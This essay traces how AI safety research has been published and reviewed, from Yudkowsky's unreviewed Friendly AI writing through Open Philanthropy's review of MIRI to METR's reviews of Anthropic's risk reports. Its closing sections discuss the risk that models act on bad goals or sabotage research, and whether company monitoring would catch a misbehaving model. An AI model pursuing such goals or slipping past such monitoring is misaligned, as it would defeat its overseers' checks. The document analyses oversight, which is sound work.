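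Philosophers call this kind of proposal an idealised preference theory, and Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky had neither cited nor answered any of the many objections to such theories. He pointed to David Sobel, who had argued that nobody could have all the relevant information at once. For example, to know whether you would prefer a sheltered village life, you would need to know what it is like to live there without ever having imagined a city, and someone who knows about cities can't experience that. Other philosophers worry that your final wishes might depend on the order in which you learned things, or that a fully informed version of you would be too unlike you to have any authority over your life.

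Yudkowsky's proposal partly answers the worry about order. If learning the same facts in different orders leads to different wishes, the predictions diverge and the AI shouldn't act on them. Requiring convergence does little to answer the worry about authority, though, because the idealised people might all agree on something that everyone now alive would hate. A philosopher who knew the literature would have looked for replies to both worries and found neither under a familiar name.

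The best evidence that the vocabulary mattered comes from Wei Dai, one of Yudkowsky's closest readers. After Muehlhauser used the term "idealized preference", Dai did a quick search and found that some of his own objections to Yudkowsky's theory were standard. The private vocabulary had therefore kept at least one insider from finding relevant work too.

When Yudkowsky argued that human wishes are complicated, he appealed to his readers' intuitions and did not cite affective neuroscience, the field that studies pleasure and desire. Muehlhauser thought that evidence from this field overwhelmingly confirmed Yudkowsky's claim.

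### Who couldn't read whom

Yudkowsky agreed that the 2004 paper needed rewriting, but he was less impressed by the literature Muehlhauser wanted him to cite. He had opened a paper by Sobel, hoping for useful details about how to define an extrapolated volition, and given up after a couple of pages. He scanned the rest and decided not to read it until someone produced a "human-readable version". This experience prompted his remark that anyone who published in a philosophy journal would have to write a separate essay to explain the ideas.

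He was not sure he wanted academics to be able to win prestige by writing obscure papers about Friendly AI. He suggested that perhaps the Institute should put a fence around the subject and tell people who couldn't write plain English to stay out.

Muehlhauser agreed that Sobel's paper was a bad model and said it was wise not to read it, although it was a major work on informed preference. But he didn't think the Institute could keep academics out of the subject, because they were already writing about it, mostly as machine ethics. The Institute could not stop them from writing badly, but it could write clearly in the same journals, where its work might stand out. Another commenter, a mathematician, thought that specialised vocabulary often reflects the depth of a subject. He often found papers in mathematics harder to read than papers in biology.

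Muehlhauser had a similar experience with Yudkowsky's paper. He tried to read it a few times but got so confused that he stopped before he fully understood it. He was already convinced that Friendly AI was the most important thing he could work on, so a philosopher with no prior interest would probably have given up sooner.

Yudkowsky's complaint was a fair criticism of one paper, and probably of many others, but it doesn't justify inventing new terms. A reader stuck on Sobel can look up his terms in other philosophers' work or ask a colleague. In 2004, someone stuck on "spread" or "muddle" had almost nobody to ask but Yudkowsky and the people on his mailing list.

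### How experts decide what to read

A commenter on the 2011 post doubted that journals were the problem, since *Time* magazine had mentioned the Institute's plan to build Friendly AI and any curious machine ethicist could have looked it up. Muehlhauser replied that academics have far more to read than time to read it, and that reading only peer-reviewed work is a useful filter. Any who opened the 2004 paper anyway would recognise an idealised preference theory, see no reply to the usual objections, and reasonably stop reading. He thought they would be missing something valuable, but he sympathised.

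He gave the example of Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a philosopher who worked on related questions. Lokhorst might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might not have wanted to risk spending time on work that nobody had submitted to a journal.

Vance suspected that people who complain about the lack of peer review are mostly uninterested for other reasons, and would not take the Institute seriously even if it did publish. Muehlhauser asked him to imagine a busy academic who received *Creating Friendly AI* from one person and "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", a chapter Muehlhauser had written with Louie Helm, from another. Muehlhauser thought the chapter looked much less like the work of cranks than *Creating Friendly AI* did, even though neither he nor Helm had a post at an elite university.

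Some readers do filter this way. In the later discussion among effective altruists about whether to write papers, one scientifically trained participant said they immediately dismissed the claims in any publication that had not been peer reviewed. According to a LessWrong commenter's paraphrase, a speaker at a conference for sceptics saw no reason to treat unreviewed work any differently from the ramblings of the man behind Time Cube, a notoriously incoherent website. Readers who apply that rule would have dismissed Perelman's preprints, and they seldom find out what was in the work they dismiss.

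### How much harm did it do?

By early 2011, Muehlhauser had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics. He concluded that on the most important issues, the field had not quite caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking from about 2001. He thought one likely cause was that the Institute had never used machine ethicists' language and journals to share its advances.

This is decent evidence that the ideas had not spread, but weaker evidence about why. Muehlhauser was a recent convert, and saying that the field hadn't caught up with Yudkowsky assumes that Yudkowsky was ahead. Many machine ethicists were also more interested in the robots and software that companies were about to sell than in superintelligence. Yudkowsky's refereed chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008, had not changed the field by 2011 either, although machine ethicists might not have thought to look in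 a book about catastrophes.

The absence of papers harmed the Institute's reputation in some places. A commenter on Muehlhauser's April 2011 post quoted an article called "The Singularity as Religion". Its author complained that many believers in the Singularity showed no interest in writing for peer-reviewed journals, and compared their work to "cargo cult science", the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that copies the outward forms of science but lacks the honesty that makes it reliable.

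Another commenter pointed out that the psychologists Feynman criticised had published papers. If the Institute had published the same arguments in journals without testing them better, it would have fitted Feynman's description more closely. The article's author also objected that nobody could test the claims until some indefinite future, and publishing in journals could not have changed that. But a few papers would have answered the complaint that the Institute wasn't trying.

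The reader who ignored AI risk until Bostrom wrote about it is a clearer case of harm. That reader had thought Yudkowsky's ideas "glib and crankish" and blamed only his writing style. But Bostrom wrote more conventionally, worked at Oxford and published in journals, and we can't tell which of these made the difference.

The leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky and omitted machine ethics, which is evidence that the work remained legible to outsiders. Machine ethicists had used standard vocabulary and published in the expected journals, as Muehlhauser was urging the Institute to do, and their work was still left out. That fits Yudkowsky's view that competent AI researchers would judge ideas by their relevance. However, the textbook cited one of his refereed chapters, so it doesn't show that the self-published work could have reached the same readers on its own.

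A less famous case is better evidence that it could. Under the April 2011 post, a commenter reported that they had just read a dissertation by a philosophy student at Rutgers, whose philosophy department was among the top-ranked in the world. The student named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and *Creating Friendly AI* as inspirations, and discussed the last at the greatest length. Yudkowsky had written it in 2001, without peer review and before he made much effort to sound like an academic. The commenter still wanted the Institute to publish in mainstream journals.

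A determined outsider could therefore understand and use the work. But most experts won't put that much effort into reading a stranger's website, and the Institute needed some of them.

### What Muehlhauser wanted from papers

Muehlhauser changed his mind more than once about publishing in journals. In April 2011 he argued against it, partly because the Institute could more easily collaborate with established academics who had already met academia's requirements, as Carl Shulman had been doing. A commenter asked how that differed from publishing in journals, since Shulman would be a co-author. Muehlhauser answered that most such papers had only thanked Shulman in the acknowledgements. Papers like these could spread the Institute's ideas, but readers would not learn where the ideas came from.

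In June 2012, when he disowned both posts, Vance asked him what the papers were for. He gave five purposes:

- To interest smart people whom cheaper methods don't reach, including busy people who use peer review as a filter.
- To save time, because the Institute couldn't have a personal conversation with everyone who was interested, and blog posts were often too disorganised and ambiguous to replace one.
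- To gain some prestige and credibility with the people it cared about.
- To show that it could do serious research. Most people would not be convinced by a list of blog posts, or by a report that Yudkowsky had done some work he could never reveal.
- To force its writers to be clearer and to connect their work with the relevant research.

He hadn't thought to list original research as a reason for writing papers, and when he noticed this he decided not to add it. The Institute's papers sometimes contained new results, but that wasn't why it wrote them.

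Muehlhauser treated papers mainly as translations. This answers much of Vance's criticism, since a slow translation can still be useful to people who don't know the original language. Treating papers this way also meant that the Institute didn't have to choose one format. When Karnofsky complained about vagueness, Muehlhauser listed six documents as his attempts at clarification, including two chapters for an academic volume and a list of frequently asked questions. He thought that a scholarly wiki on AI risk might save even more time than papers.

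But his position has a weakness, because someone who writes a paper only to explain settled conclusions to outsiders has less reason to change them when a referee objects. Muehlhauser's fifth purpose partly fixes this, since authors often discover that an argument doesn't work when they try to write it out.

### Oxford's share of the work

The Singularity Institute also relied on the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to make the subject respectable. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser noted that he had argued, a few weeks before Bostrom did, for having one group inside academia and one outside. The Oxford group published many peer-reviewed papers, as well as books with Oxford University Press, and held conferences, while the Singularity Institute could do research on Friendly AI that the mainstream found weird.

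Muehlhauser admitted that his own organisation, the Singularity Institute, published less than the Oxford group and lacked its standing. He thought the Institute was better placed to run the proposed wiki, to reach young mathematicians in unusual ways, and to write up the open problems in Friendly AI, since Yudkowsky had spent more time than anyone on the mathematical ones. The Oxford group had focused its research on AI risk for nine months and planned to continue for at least another year. It had just hired Daniel Dewey, one of the Institute's research associates.

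The arrangement worked to some extent, though slowly. Bostrom explained Coherent Extrapolated Volition under that name in *Superintelligence*, ten years after Yudkowsky proposed it, and compared it with other ways of giving an AI good goals. Academics who would never have opened Yudkowsky's paper could then read about the idea in a book from a university press.

Relying on a university has its own risks. In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money or hiring, and the university closed it in April 2024.

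### Krueger and Byrnes

The dispute returned in 2023. By then, far more academics were working on machine learning, and some were becoming interested in AI safety. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, wrote a LessWrong post about his conversations with safety researchers outside universities. He had urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Krueger concluded that they lacked an incentive, and that funders should pay them only if they produced "legible outputs".

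Krueger added, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish avoid competition from people with more skill and experience, and make newcomers come to them. A commenter thought it much more plausible that these researchers exaggerated the drawbacks of publishing because formatting papers and dealing with reviewers is boring. Another noted that anyone can read a forum post for free, while many journals charge. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of not publishing, whatever people's motives were.

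Several commenters had seen that effect. One had shown forum articles to machine learning researchers, some of whom said they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason. Others said the work had too little connection to code and mathematics for them to judge, and that they couldn't call it wrong because they weren't sure what it meant. A former academic working in mainstream machine learning found research on LessWrong even harder to understand than academic papers. Another commenter complained that a group on the site was applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had thought of it before.

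Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment with ideas from neuroscience, gave the best reply to Krueger. He distinguished between figuring things out, explaining them to other safety researchers, and explaining them to the wider machine learning community. He agreed that the last was worth some effort, but suspected that safety researchers were already doing too much of it. He said that people with university jobs did it constantly and that good ideas would spread through them. For some projects, he thought, getting papers into conferences would cut the amount of real research by half or more.

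Byrnes compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time improving models with other specialists, in their own jargon. He also doubted that conference papers were the best way to reach outsiders. He argued that a blog post without insider terms might do as well and would take far less time. Authors who wanted something citable could post a preprint.

He cited his own career as evidence. After two years of full-time work, he had written no peer-reviewed papers on alignment. He wrote some posts specifically for neuroscientists, emailed them for comments when he discussed their work, and asked them questions about their papers. Authors sometimes told him he might be the first person other than their collaborators and referees to have read a paper in detail. He was confident that many more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have known them if he had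 spent the same time on journal articles.

Another commenter, who wrote for both journals and forums, answered that Byrnes was unusually energetic and had a PhD. A young researcher with neither advantage would have more trouble getting a neuroscientist to reply. This commenter also thought that researchers naturally undervalue publication because most of the benefit goes to other people. Researchers can also easily believe they are making progress when they are repeating work they have never heard of, which a referee would quickly point out.

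If publishing halves what a researcher figures out, each result has to become at least twice as useful to make up for it. Publishing seems likely to be worthwhile for a short experimental paper, which may need only a few weeks of extra work. It seems less likely to be worthwhile for speculative work that only a dozen people are equipped to use. Krueger and Byrnes may each have been right about the researchers they had in mind, which is a good reason not to make all funding depend on papers.

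### Insularity since 2024

Social scientists have since studied the community from outside. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, examined how it produces and spreads ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argued that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, had merged into one community with shared values and methods, and that its members in companies, universities and policy organisations were carrying its ideas into public debate.

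On this account, insiders' ideas had become influential before most outsiders could evaluate them. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Shazeda Ahmed gave the example of some computer science professors who had accepted money from a fund linked to effective altruism to take time off teaching, and had thought of it as an ordinary grant. She had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention their connection with the movement. Peer review would not necessarily reveal such connections unless the journal required authors to disclose who had paid for the work.

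The study describes a culture and doesn't measure how well outsiders understand it. It appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors helped review one another's papers, so its review wasn't especially detached either. When someone posted the introduction on LessWrong, a reader found it hard to follow and couldn't work out the main point, which is much the same as what Yudkowsky had said about Sobel.

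The filter that Muehlhauser described is still in use. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of AI safety research, covers only peer-reviewed work. The review acknowledges that this excludes a significant part of the field, including preprints and the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Wanting a standard of quality is a sensible reason for the restriction, but anyone who learns about AI safety from the review will miss much of what people in the field read.

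Outsiders can also overestimate how far insiders agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, which revealed more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. The field seemed more divided on many important questions than an outsider might suppose.

Academic suspicion has partly faded. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger said that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". By late 2025, Naomi Saphra of Harvard was calling safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. But academics who study language processing still complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignored academic venues and kept reinventing existing methods. Muehlhauser made the same complaint about "volition", but the newcomers are now duplicating experiments and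 code as well as concepts. Transformer disclosed that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds much of the field.

Writing papers hasn't solved the problem of trust. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The sample is small, and new papers have rarely been replicated by the time they are published. Still, an outsider may understand a paper fully and have no way of knowing whether its results would hold up. Papers also don't guarantee that researchers in neighbouring fields will talk to each other. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly kept to their own communities, with only fragile connections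 between them.

Readers can now ask a language model what an unfamiliar term means and which older literature covers the same idea, so a private vocabulary is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2011. But these models can also write plausible papers much faster than anyone can read them, which gives busy experts more reason to filter what they read.

Some alignment researchers want to build a better filter themselves. *An Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal for the field, and a follow-up post with the same title lists making the best results legible to outsiders among the journal's aims. One reader of the first announcement thought general academics would not feel it was addressed to them, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". The editors replied that they hadn't been aiming at LessWrong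 readers in particular, that the wording was "just how we tend to talk", and that they would work on it.

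## Can work be reviewed well without journals?

The case for bypassing journals is stronger if work can be reviewed well without them. A good reviewer knows the subject well enough to find the mistakes and doesn't depend on the author for money, friendship or ideas. The author has to answer the criticism or lose something by ignoring it. Outsiders also need a record of what the reviewer objected to and what the author did about it.

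Journals only partly meet these four conditions. Editors look for experts, though referees still miss many errors and often disagree. The referees are usually independent, and authors have to answer them because the editor can refuse to print the paper. But the public record is poor because most journals keep the reports secret. Readers learn only that a paper passed, and a rejection leaves no public trace. Schwarz's blog post about the paper he refereed was an exception.

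### Comments and votes

Anyone with an account can comment on a LessWrong post. Votes on posts and comments count for more when they come from users whose own writing has scored well. The Alignment Forum works in much the same way but has a smaller, approved membership.

Experts can comment on a post within hours, as they did on Yudkowsky's decision theory, but nobody makes sure that they do. A post on a popular subject may get a hundred comments while a technical post gets none. If nobody objects, readers can't tell whether specialists checked the argument or never read it.

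Reviewers' lack of independence is a bigger problem. Weighted votes give the most influence to people the community already likes, and many of them learned to reason from the same posts. Authors also don't have to reply to criticism. Ignoring a popular objection can be embarrassing, but Yudkowsky hardly changed his 2010 manuscript after readers criticised it. The forum is best at preserving criticism, because objections stay under the post for years, including those the author never answered.

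### Reviewing old posts

Most comments on a post arrive within days, before anyone has had time to use its ideas. In December 2019, LessWrong's organisers started a yearly review of posts that were at least a year old. Readers nominate posts, review them and then vote with a limited number of points, so a strong vote for one post leaves fewer points for others. The first round covered 2018 and led to a set of five small printed books. "Embedded Agents", by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, came first in the vote. It introduces the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

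The delay gives the process an advantage over journals, whose referees have to guess whether a new idea will prove useful. But a post needs nominations to be considered, so the process mostly chooses among posts that people already liked. Someone who thinks a whole line of research is mistaken has little reason to spend December reviewing it. The voters were LessWrong regulars, so MIRI's first place is weak evidence of what an independent expert would have thought.

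In 2021, three Alignment Forum contributors tried something closer to refereeing. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret asked for posts to review, then published long, signed reviews on the forum, where the authors could answer. The posts they reviewed included one by Daniel Kokotajlo on what developers could build with a trillion times more computing power and a research agenda by Demski on how an AI could learn human norms.

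Having reviewers commit to reading the whole post carefully was better than waiting for comments. However, they produced only a few reviews. Careful reviewing is slow, and no funding or publication depended on the results.

### Open Philanthropy's twelve reviewers

Much more depended on the review that Open Philanthropy organised in 2016, when it was deciding whether to fund MIRI. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that MIRI lacked impressive endorsements, and he could now pay for an assessment.

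Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months. It asked MIRI to favour newer staff, to see what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers. MIRI sent four papers and one unpublished result, all from "Agent Foundations", its programme of theoretical research on how a highly reliable AI would reason.

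Christiano and three other technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, divided up the four papers so that two of them read each one. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. They judged the quality, novelty and difficulty of the work, while the advisers focused mainly on whether it would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey, by then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisers and decision-makers then met for a day to compare impressions.

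Before the papers went out, Nate Soares of MIRI predicted how the outside reviewers would react. He published the predictions with his reply to the reviews (in the table, "indifferent" replaces his "meh"):

| Paper | Forecast: bad / indifferent / good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% / 65% / 10% | Impressive and exceptionally well written |
| Optimal Predictors (a draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
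| Inductive Coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | Apparently sound, but not very interesting |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning | 35% / 57% / 8% | Easy to obtain, with gaps in the proofs |

### What the reviewers found

The first paper is about software that has to approve its own replacement. Such a program might check a mathematical proof that the new version is safe, and the new version would later have to do the same for its successor. Gödel's theorems prevent a logical system of this kind from proving its own consistency. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got around this by assuming the existence of ever larger infinite sets. With enough of them, a program can reason about a program that reasons about a program, to any chosen depth.

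The outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noticed that Fallenstein and Kumar had described a proof system inside the logic but apparently hadn't built a working checker for it there, which a self-updating program would need. A non-specialist could easily miss this. This review and most of the others are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

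"Inductive Coherence" is about uncertainty in mathematics. Nobody knows the 10^100th digit of π, so it seems reasonable to give a 10% probability that it is 7. Ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the answer is already fixed. The paper describes a method that keeps revising such probabilities as it works through more proofs.

One outside reviewer pointed out that the method's running time is doubly exponential. If it takes 2^(2^n) steps, it needs about four billion when n is 5 and roughly 10^308 when n is 10. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could tell how close an early estimate was to its final value. MIRI replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) that it wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that even an impractically slow method was progress because earlier ideal methods can't be computed at all.

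The fourth paper had harsher outside reviewers. It considers how to predict the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write out a correct proof. They also disagreed about earlier work. One believed nobody else had studied unlimited delays, while the other cited two papers whose results already allowed for them.

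The second of these reviewers found several problems in the proof of the main theorem, but suspected that it could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws. In his reply to the review, he agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications. These dealt with two of the objections, but Soares did not mention a third, that one step treated a random quantity as if it were fixed. A journal editor would normally have sent the revised proof back to the reviewer. Soares replied after Open Philanthropy had made its decision, so the grant process did not depend on whether his reply was complete.

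The same reviewer suggested a simpler standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters who have done well so far. Soares had a better answer to this suggestion, because the paper already included a case where the method fails. Suppose one coin toss decides a long run of results, which you see only when the run ends. If the run is all heads, the method then gives more weight to whoever always predicts heads, although the next toss is equally likely to land tails. The reviewer might have withdrawn the objection if the two could have discussed it.

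### Could bad reviews count against the work?

MIRI had also warned that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky expected useful safety techniques to have cores so simple that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

This could be true, but it makes the research hard to evaluate. Suppose that reviewers are unimpressed by 80% of important work of this kind and 95% of unimportant work. These percentages are invented, though Soares did give an 80% chance of an unenthusiastic outside reaction to "Inductive Coherence". Someone who starts out thinking that a result has a 50% chance of being important should lower that to only 46% after an unimpressed review, but raise it to 80% after an enthusiastic one. So on MIRI's own account, a good review would have helped its case much more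 than a bad one would have hurt it.

Open Philanthropy took the warning seriously but did not see a better way to judge progress. Its advisers compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would be considerably more productive. They also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that looks like a good judgement, because the leading AI systems were all built with deep learning.

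### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 for one. MIRI (2016) reported that this was still its largest grant to date. The funder wasn't sure its low opinion of the research was right, hoped MIRI's newer work on machine learning would be better, and wanted more people and more approaches in the field. It also took into account the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

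The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for its early, detailed explanations of why it is hard to give an AI the right goals, which Open Philanthropy dated to as early as 2001. So MIRI got part of the grant for the kind of self-published work it had never sent to referees, while the papers that experts had just reviewed counted mostly against MIRI.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction, the unpublished fifth result from 2016, by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. Only Dewey and Christiano had assessed the result in 2016, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.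 It combined the aims of "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on delays, neither of which Soares found especially compelling on its own.

Open Philanthropy also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had made more grants in the field by then. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it thought the case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" was now much stronger.

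One excellent review can justify a change like this, particularly for a funder willing to fund long shots. But it matters how many reviewers were consulted. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about unimportant work, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent reviewers will be. Open Philanthropy didn't name the 2017 reviewer, so outsiders can't judge how much weight the opinion deserved.

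### Was it better than a journal?

The commissioned review was far more thorough than ordinary refereeing. No journal referee would have assessed whether the whole research agenda was worthwhile, or spent 100 hours doing so. MIRI also had a strong reason to cooperate, since it could receive up to $3 million.

Reviewers who were both independent and knowledgeable were harder to find. Most of the professors had no connection with MIRI, but they knew little about why it wanted these results. Christiano had thought about the subject for longest and tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding, but people also tend to keep thinking about research they find promising. Dewey had been a research associate at MIRI, and Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the same effective altruism community as many of its own staff.

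Open Philanthropy published more of its review than a journal would. It released all five outside reports on the three finished papers and four of the six reports by its advisers, along with MIRI's predictions and reply. A reader can find an objection to the proof in a report, read the answer, and notice what is missing. However, the reviewers were anonymous, and Open Philanthropy only summarized its reasons for doubting the agenda as a whole.

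A funder can't do this for every paper. The alignment journal that MacKinlay and Riedel announced in 2026 is meant to make specialist review routine. Its editors will be able to insist on answers, which a forum can't do, but they will probably have the same trouble finding referees who understand the work and aren't close to its authors.

### Reviews of AI companies' safety reports

Journals are even less suited to the reports that AI companies now publish on the dangers of their own models. In October 2025, Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The report concludes that there is a very low, but not negligible, risk that Anthropic's models would act on bad goals and contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Karnofsky, the Institute's best-known critic,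 was one of the four authors and was now submitting his own organisation's claims to outsiders.

For that review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A journal referee normally gets only a manuscript. That may be enough to check an argument about what a superintelligent AI would want, but checking a claim that a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model requires facts that only the company has.

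Anthropic also revised its reports while METR was reviewing them. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it did the same for two versions of another report's section on the risks of AI automating research, and promised a further review if the final public text changed significantly. Even in the updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. This process resembles a journal's rounds of revision, except that the report was already public and no editor could withdraw it.

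METR's review of the next report shows how useful this access can be. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from its models having bad goals was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that it probably was, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The first reason will get weaker as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

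Part of METR's criticism relied on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. These examples made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who checked every line of the public report could therefore still have been too confident in the monitoring.

### What the access costs

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Letting such a critical review appear is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't using the veto to protect itself. But outsiders usually can't see the reviews a company has blocked, so they can't tell how representative the published ones are.

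Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The first results, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

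According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The October review had no redactions, but METR had based it only on Anthropic's internal report. This time METR had more access and saw more that it couldn't publish. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders can therefore tell how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

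Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked in a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought an auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

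More money can help with the staffing. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But METR can't do this kind of review without access, which Anthropic controls. An evaluator who offends a company may lose the only source of evidence, whereas a journal referee gets manuscripts from an editor and can expect more of them even after offending an author.

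The reviewed document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment. Claude may well find errors that people miss, but few reviewers could be less independent.

Cotra, a researcher who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, much as Karnofsky thought the Institute's claims were in 2012. She also wants companies to learn from one another's safety practices through public reports. Anthropic said it made the November redactions to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The details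 that would most help outsiders check a review can be the same ones a company most wants to keep from its competitors.
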